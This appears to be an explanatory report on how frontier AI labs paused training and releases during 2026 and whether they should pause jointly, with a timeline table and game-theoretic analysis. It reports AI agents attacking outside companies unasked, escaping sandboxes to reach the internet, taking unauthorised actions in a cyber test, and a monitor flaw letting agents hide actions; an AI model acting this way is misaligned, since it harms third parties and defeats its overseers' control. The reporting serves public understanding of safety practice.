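# Should frontier AI labs pause together at points of danger, and what does a pause by one lab signal?

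## What a pause is, and how the question arose

In AI policy, a pause is a temporary stop to a named activity at a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The usual American examples are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. For years, most of the people who called for a pause worked outside these companies. During 2026 the labs began to delay training runs and hold back models, and some of their leaders asked rivals to slow down with them. That raised two questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether labs should stop together when a model reaches an agreed point of danger, and the second is what to conclude when one lab stops by itself.

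Neither question has an answer until someone says what exactly the lab would stop doing.

### What there is to stop

A lab takes each new model through roughly four stages, though they overlap in practice. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data and picks up its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In later training, the lab shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for completing tasks, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that can work through a long job with little help. In the third stage, the lab's own staff use the model, and in the fourth, the lab releases it to customers.

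Pausing pretraining delays the next generation of models but doesn't change existing ones. Smaller-scale research can continue. UA.News reported that when Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that such research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time. Pausing later training leaves the lab with a half-finished model, which it can resume training at any time.

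A pause in releasing a model is the kind the public notices. It keeps the model away from people who might misuse it, and it costs the lab sales. But the lab's researchers may still use the model every day. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A lab that withholds a model from customers while its engineers keep using it therefore does little to slow its own progress. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI similarly said that rules covering only public models might "slow access without slowing the frontier".

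Stopping internal use addresses this directly, but few labs would want to do it for long. A milder version is a fixed waiting period after training, during which the lab may not use the new model to make later models more capable. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. By the end of November 2026, the company had also held back a pretraining run, the full internal deployment of one model and the general release of others. "Anthropic has paused" could therefore have meant several things that autumn, with quite different effects on safety and on the race.

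### Unilateral, parallel, coordinated, conditional

Who else stops, and why, also matters. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, are a few months apart in development, and Alder's testers find that its newest model hides its mistakes from the staff who check its work.

In a unilateral pause, Alder stops pretraining the successor until it understands the problem, whatever Birch does. Birch can use those months to catch up.

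Now suppose Birch's managers read Alder's findings, run the same checks on their own model, dislike the results and stop their own pretraining a week later. This is a parallel pause, in which both labs have stopped but neither has promised the other anything. Birch can start again at any time without breaking its word, and Alder may not find out until Birch releases its next model.

A coordinated pause requires the two labs to have agreed on shared conditions. They might have agreed that both would stop pretraining if either lab's model failed a particular test, and that both would resume once an outside assessor was satisfied with the repair. The failed test is then the trigger, the event that starts the pause. Alaga and Schuett described an early version of such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps, starting with tests for dangerous capabilities, and takes effect every time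 a model fails.

Finally, Alder might keep training and announce that it will stop if Birch does. This is a conditional pledge, and it doesn't by itself lead to a pause. Even if Birch makes the same pledge, both labs can keep training without breaking their promises, because neither has to stop until the other does. For a pause to begin, one lab has to stop first or the two have to settle on a date, which would be an agreement.

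Anthropic's pledge in the June 2026 essay is of this last kind, but with more hedging. The company "expects" that it would slow down or temporarily pause if verification systems existed, which they do not yet, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### Pausing and pacing

Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities advance without stopping development. The term spread in the summer of 2026, and lab leaders prefer it to "pause". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing means companies take enough time, without halting training, to align their models (get them to pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so.

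In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because he opposes halting AI development as a whole and the delay affected only pretraining. Short pauses of single activities are one way to pace development. Still, because "pause" can mean either, a lab can take credit for pausing while arguing against pauses, so there is good reason to ask each time which activity has stopped and for how long.

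Some critics think labs should stop rather than pace themselves. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first wrote that Amodei wants to slow to about 50, when the only sane thing is to stop the car. After reading the details of the November proposals, he corrected the figure to 85. The comparison assumes that the driver sees no further by going slower. Amodei thinks slowing down would help, because today's models are rich material for research into what goes wrong with AI, and studying them before stronger ones arrive should make the dangers ahead clearer. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether that research can produce results before AI causes a catastrophe.

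Amodei also rejects a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The worry about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and his only remaining reasons would be the benefits of AI and his belief that labs can build it safely.

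### The letter that nobody obeyed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an overview of such appeals. No lab observed the pause.

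That same year, lab leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amodei acknowledged the danger by signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, TIME reported. The statement did not commit them to any restrictions. The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety.

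Amodei later wrote that the 2023 idea "made little sense" at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment.

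This is plausible as a judgment about laboratory research, but it leaves out the work people could have done on how one lab could check another's pause. That work did not need a 2026 model. Anthropic's own June essay points out that the infrastructure and trust behind past arms control inspections took decades to build, and that the world does not have decades now. Six months might not have been enough to make much progress.

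### Machines that build machines

Two developments in 2026 changed the labs' public position. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable models, which then do the same. A lab's engineers give a model some of the coding and experiments needed to build its successor, which speeds up the work. The successor is better at these tasks, so it speeds up the next round even more. If people eventually stop taking part in the process, its pace will depend largely on the supply of computing power.

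In their June essay for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that this full version has not arrived and is not inevitable. As evidence that part of the loop already works, they report that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Models are further behind at judging what to try next. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, the best Anthropic model they tested, to the researcher's own move in 64% of cases. Where the researcher's move had been strong, models came out ahead only about 20% of the time.

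Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported scepticism about the essay. In November, METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News. This is a real acceleration, but it is far short of AI running a lab on its own.

The prospect is a reason to pause, but it also makes pausing alone riskier for a lab. Faster progress leaves less time to notice a flaw, and a flaw in one model could carry over into the models it builds and grow worse. If each advance speeds up the next, however, a lab that stops alone for two months may fall behind by more than two months' worth of progress.

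Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Fortune (2026) reported this as "urging an industrywide pause", which is stronger than their call to prepare for one. They say a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. The labs must also agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Favaro and Clark accept that one lab could pause alone immediately, but say this would mostly change which lab is ahead.

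The second development came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The damage was small, but Amodei worried about agents that were equally misaligned and much more capable. He names this incident and recursive self-improvement as the two things that persuaded him the labs must slow down.

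### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, with the Hugging Face attack still in the news, employees of the frontier labs published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools that the world would need if it wanted to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of AI research. Their reason is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask any lab to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

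Willison noted that the list had grown to 1,324 names by early August. It included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. According to a rough count quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed by the first evening. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest.

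The signatories agreed on rather little beyond the request itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the site made on the first day, preserves 70 of their public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" and says that survival depends on coordinating to slow it. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet.

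They differ as much over who should control a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, wants labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that any resulting tools will not be "expansive or excessive", and Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, warns that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed but insisted that the United States keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance, which would rule out most unilateral pauses.

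So the statement is good evidence that many people inside the labs want a brake to exist, but it doesn't show much about whether they would agree on when to use it. It had to be vague to get its signatures. thezvi thought this was an acceptable compromise, since people could support preparation without first agreeing on how bad the risks are. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the result "softpedaling" and objected in particular to the phrase "may need".

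The companies' leaders soon went further than their employees. On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). In theory any of them could have slowed down at any time, as Huamani and Chan pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but they were racing each other, two of them had been preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House did not want to lose ground to China. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. At the start of December there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

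## What the labs paused in 2026, and what their rivals did

Each pause in 2026 was voluntary, since no law required the labs to stop anything. In nearly every case, the lab stopped one activity and continued others. The table lists the pauses roughly in order. RL stands for reinforcement learning, the part of later training in which a lab rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Lab | What stopped | How long | What went on | Reason given | What outsiders could confirm |
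|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Use by selected companies from April | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Partner companies had the model |
| OpenAI | Staff access to a model for long tasks | Unstated; disclosed 20 July | Work on new tests and alignment | Failures that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI's account only |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; disclosed 18 August | Other research, under new controls | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's account and figures |
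| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs | Need for more evidence of alignment | OpenAI's account only |
| OpenAI | Astra's release, and Astra work in less secure environments | From 7 August; cleared for release by 1 September | Training of other models | Possible "critical" hacking ability | A White House official knew of the delay |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Other training; release of Fable 5.1 | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Anthropic's account only |
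| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unstated; disclosed by 15 September | Unstated | Safety and security concerns | Mark Zuckerberg's account only |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Attacks by AI agents on OpenAI's own defences | A model's unauthorised internet access | Two outside groups found flaws but had not verified the repairs |
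| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Unstated | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | The model's absence from the market |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller-scale research | Security and alignment; no incident | A share prospectus mentioned a delay |
| Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Sale of existing models | Misuse | The models' absence from the market |
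| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | Safety and security work with the model | Time to study the model first | Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt |

### A summer of incidents

The year's first hold affected only release. On 7 April Amodei announced that Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to make widely available yet. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* pointed out that Anthropic had built the model, run the tests and stood to benefit if people thought it brilliant. But Google, a direct competitor, joined the programme for selected companies to search their own code for flaws with Mythos, and Mint took the participation of such companies as a sign that the danger was credible. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile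 commentary on Anthropic's later pauses, Amodei later wrote on X that the hold had lasted from February to June and had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI's first pause involved a model that only its own staff were using. On 20 July, the company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended access to the model, which was trained for long tasks, after limited use revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. That same day, it shut down the service that training runs used to execute code, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It restored a more limited version fairly quickly and then decided case by case which work could resume.

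On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. By then the two weeks were over, but its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller runs went ahead so that researchers could see how the models behaved before scaling up. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

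By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then had to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration of its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This does not confirm which training runs stopped.

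In September, OpenAI published more useful evidence in the form of figures on how it had used its chips. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the July shutdown sharply reduced the computing power used for RL training because it affected infrastructure that all such training shared. The August restrictions applied specifically to Astra. In the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. Researchers also described finding other uses for the chips.

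These are OpenAI's own figures for one week and one type of training, and the replacement experiments may have been less valuable than the ones it had planned. Still, a lab with idle chips has good reason to use them on something else, so a pause that covers one model can leave the lab's total research effort almost unchanged, even if everyone respects it.

On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this reversed the two companies' usual roles. At the end of the month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had suspended internal cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, the higher-risk RL environments, the computer settings in which its unreleased models practise tasks. If "several weeks" means at least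 three, some of those environments were already off when Anthropic said it didn't need a pause. The two statements are compatible, because the first was about whole models and the second about parts of their training, but the first would have given readers in mid-August the wrong impression.

Two incidents reported in late July had prompted the halt, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic used the pause to build an automated monitor for the risky environments and modified those environments so that training would not reward the model for evading the monitor. Most RL had resumed by the time of the announcement, though some environments were still awaiting human review. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy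 work and gave pretraining researchers safeguard tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

Anthropic probably wasn't following OpenAI, because its pause had probably begun before OpenAI disclosed its own two-week pause on 18 August. Both labs had just learned that their models had attacked outside organisations. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* calls these "parallel pauses", which seems right because similar accidents led the two companies to similar decisions. It also points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of its pause and that OpenAI was about to release Astra. Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time earlier, so its release is weak evidence of how much training Anthropic had stopped in August.

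Safety may not have been the only motive. OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. He still considered the effort legitimate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also welcomed it. In her view, pacing has no fixed length, and a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard.

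### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next pause was wider. After an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training, evaluating and internally running its most capable models. RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing. That date is probably an error, because Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gave 20 September at the time.

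The same month, news also emerged that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration, and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed the problems and barred internet access for frontier training before resuming. It said that none of the escape routes would have let agents get out easily while evading its monitors.

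This pause led to repairs that OpenAI could describe in detail, some of them to public software. Outsiders could confirm less about the company's own systems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, announced on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

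On 28 September, with training still stopped, news came that OpenAI would also not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its researchers had voiced safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By early December, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a headline linked from HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線*. If the headline is accurate, customers got a successor about two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

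Less is known about Meta's pause. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay may have been partly due to an incident Meta disclosed in August, in which a Muse model hacked another company during a security test. Meta blamed the incident on a "misconfiguration".

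### Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run differed from the earlier pauses because no incident prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company aimed to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. Anthropic had already moved dozens of specialists to security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it was replacing outside suppliers' software with its own where it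 could.

Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had disclosed the delay a month earlier, in its share prospectus of 26 October, where it said it had recently put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". The blogger scorns the whole announcement but believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than a blog post alone. But outsiders can't verify the length of the delay, because they never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining begins.

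Anthropic is also holding back some new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. At least part of this hold is easier to observe. But the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so its customers already had new models.

Unlike the other measures, the 14-day waiting period has no end date. It starts again with each new model that advances the frontier. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and other safety work, which can begin immediately. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. Even a lab acting in good faith would find this hard to decide, because a tool that finds mistakes in training code, for instance, makes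 the next model both safer and quicker to build.

### What the rivals did

When one lab pauses, a rival can approve, adopt the same safety measures or slow down too. On 12 September, the day Amodei published his first pacing essay, Altman agreed with him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). A few days later, Zuckerberg mentioned the Muse delay and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. OpenAI stopped training eight days after Altman's promise, but it said it did so because a model had reached the internet.

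Something similar happened on 30 November, when OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, hours after Amodei announced the pretraining delay. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability, and the first level would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked every frontier lab to commit to the same.

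They did not announce a pause to match Anthropic's. Instead they cited their own pause in September, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Altman, in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), said that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". His position had moved towards Amodei's, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observed that the essay left open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

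The exchange of safety practices had more substance. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the labs advocated similar steps in the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September, according to Amodei. thezvi praises both labs for the commitment but finds that neither has given evaluators the full access an employee has. He explains that this kind of access is expensive and annoying because even a lab with no misconduct to hide has commercial secrets to protect.

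OpenAI also began publishing its models' perplexity over time, despite the commercial sensitivity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure of capability. Rivals can't rely on it yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, Diario TI reported.

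There is much less sign that one lab's pause led another to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause and ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of Amodei's plan, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, overlapping with Anthropic's delay. Google said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. The article is not a strong source, and its list of models needs checking against Google's announcements.

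Releases are an imperfect test of whether a rival responded to a pause. A model that appears in November may have finished training months earlier, and a rival could release it while quietly postponing the next one. Whether the rival rescheduled a training run would matter more, but the public seldom sees that. But in explaining their pauses, the labs cited their own incidents, test results and need for better security, and none said it had stopped because a rival had.

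Part of the reason other labs didn't join these pauses may be that they found out too late. OpenAI disclosed its two-week stop only after it had ended, and Anthropic had restarted most of its RL by the time it published its account. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gave others more time to respond, but the company kept releasing new products, and OpenAI and Google had little reason to think it was falling behind.

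### How much time a pause buys

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by postponing its pretraining run. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading US labs, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress and estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

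The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. During the six weeks, its researchers can test better training methods on small models, improve existing models through RL and use those models to write code. The large run can use what they have learned when it begins in January, so the resulting model should be better than one trained to the November plan. What Anthropic permanently loses is the help the new model would have given researchers if it had arrived earlier. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster. Working without it for 42 days would then lose Anthropic about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is invented and the AI Futures model is more complicated, but the calculation shows how a pause of weeks can set research back by only days.

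Lifland and his colleagues think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The model would underestimate it by more if small experiments turned out to be a poor guide to large ones, because researchers would then learn less while they waited. Profile reported that Amodei insists the smaller-scale work will fall far short of making up the lost time.

These views can be reconciled despite their different numbers. Amodei is thinking mainly about competition. If the next Claude arrives several weeks late, a rival three months behind could close a good part of the gap. Lifland is asking when AI will become dangerous, which depends on research accumulated over a much longer period and hardly at all on when one training run starts. A six-week delay can therefore set Anthropic back against its rivals and still give the world very little extra time. Its value for safety depends mostly on how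 Anthropic uses those weeks. For example, making a model's weights much harder to steal would improve safety even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days.

The 14-day waiting period has the larger effect in Lifland's model, although it sounds like the smaller concession. His first milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development, the model projects median delays of about two weeks to the first milestone and four weeks to the second. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, the projected delays are about two months to the first and 3.5 to 5 months to the second.

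In both versions, the waiting period delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by nearly twice as much. This is probably mostly because the wait recurs with every new model, whereas postponing a pretraining run delays researchers' access to only one. Each lost fortnight also matters more as AI does a larger share of the research.

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain and come from the middle of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so either could achieve less than projected. The AI Futures authors think many years of slowdown are necessary and want a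 longer waiting period than Amodei does. They still welcome the 14-day version, partly because it lets a lab practise the technique before more depends on it.

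## The case for a joint pause at agreed danger points

People at the labs often say they would accept a slower pace if their competitors did too, but can't slow down alone. In late July 2026, Altman told reporters that pacing AI as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that week blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping each lab from slowing by itself. In November, OpenAI wrote that shared safety standards would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

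If these people mean what they say, the labs are racing at a speed none of them wants, and an agreement could leave them all better off. It is harder to say whether the agreement would last, because that depends on what a lab would do once it was confident its rivals had stopped.

### Two games with one different number

Alder and Birch, the two imaginary labs a few months apart, must each decide whether to pause pretraining without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Alder's payoffs, and Birch's are the mirror image. The numbers are invented and represent everything Alder cares about, from profit to the chance of a catastrophe. Higher is better.

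| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alder continues** | 5 (prisoner's dilemma) or 3 (assurance game) | 2 |

In both games, the two labs, Alder and Birch, would rather pause together than race. Each fears pausing alone, because it would lose its position while the other lab kept creating the danger. The games differ only in what Alder gains by continuing after Birch has stopped.

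Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, are in a prisoner's dilemma. If Birch pauses, Alder gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If Birch continues, Alder gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Alder does better by continuing in either case, and so does Birch, so both continue and end up with 2. A sincere promise from Birch wouldn't help, because Alder would still do better by continuing even if it were certain that Birch would pause. To get a joint pause, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing a lab that breaks the agreement.

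In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, continuing alone gives Alder only 3, perhaps because it fears its own next model enough that a bigger lead isn't worth the added risk. Its best choice now depends on what Birch does. Let *p* be the probability that Birch pauses. Pausing gives Alder 4*p* on average, and continuing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. If Alder is only 60% sure that Birch will pause, it will continue, even though it would much prefer that both paused.

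The threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agreement gave Alder early warning that Birch was still training, so that Alder could restart quickly and pausing alone was worth 1 instead of 0. Alder would then need only a 50% chance that Birch would pause. A joint pause is harder with more labs. If Alder had four rivals, each independently 90% likely to pause, and one holdout was enough to spoil the pause, the chance that all four stopped would be about 66%, just short of the original threshold. Real labs watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, and a good agreement would make those decisions depend more on one another.

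Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, thinks people are too quick to assume that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If the first country wins the race, the chance of human extinction is 50%, and if its competitor wins, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. The first country has good reason to rush if it expects its competitor to do so. But if it expects restraint, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning.

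Suppose the first country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1 and a world led by its competitor at *v*. Suppose also that it values the world that follows mutual restraint at the average of the last two. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and restraint by both is worth 0.45(1 + *v*), which is higher whenever *v* is above about 0.11. Rushing therefore makes sense only if the country considers a world led by its competitor almost as bad as extinction.

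This result is very sensitive to the 10% figure. If going slowly cut the risk only from 50% to 45%, restraint would be the better choice only when *v* was above about 0.82, so the country would have to be nearly indifferent about who led the world. Whether the labs are in an assurance game therefore depends heavily on how far the extra time can reduce the risk.

### Which game the labs are in

The labs' public statements fit the assurance game. Anthropic's June pledge was conditional on others slowing down, and the leaders of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on the same day in September. But these statements are weak evidence, because in both games Alder is better off if Birch pauses, whether or not Alder does. Even a lab that intends to keep training therefore has reason to publicly support a joint pause.

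The labs' conduct so far could fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause in training, and Google reportedly kept launching models during Anthropic's November delay. Labs in an assurance game might have done the same, because OpenAI had not invited anyone to join its pause or said when it would end, and rivals had no good reason to put the chance of a general stop close to two thirds. If a lab kept training after it had solid assurance that its close rivals had stopped, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, but no lab has yet had that assurance.

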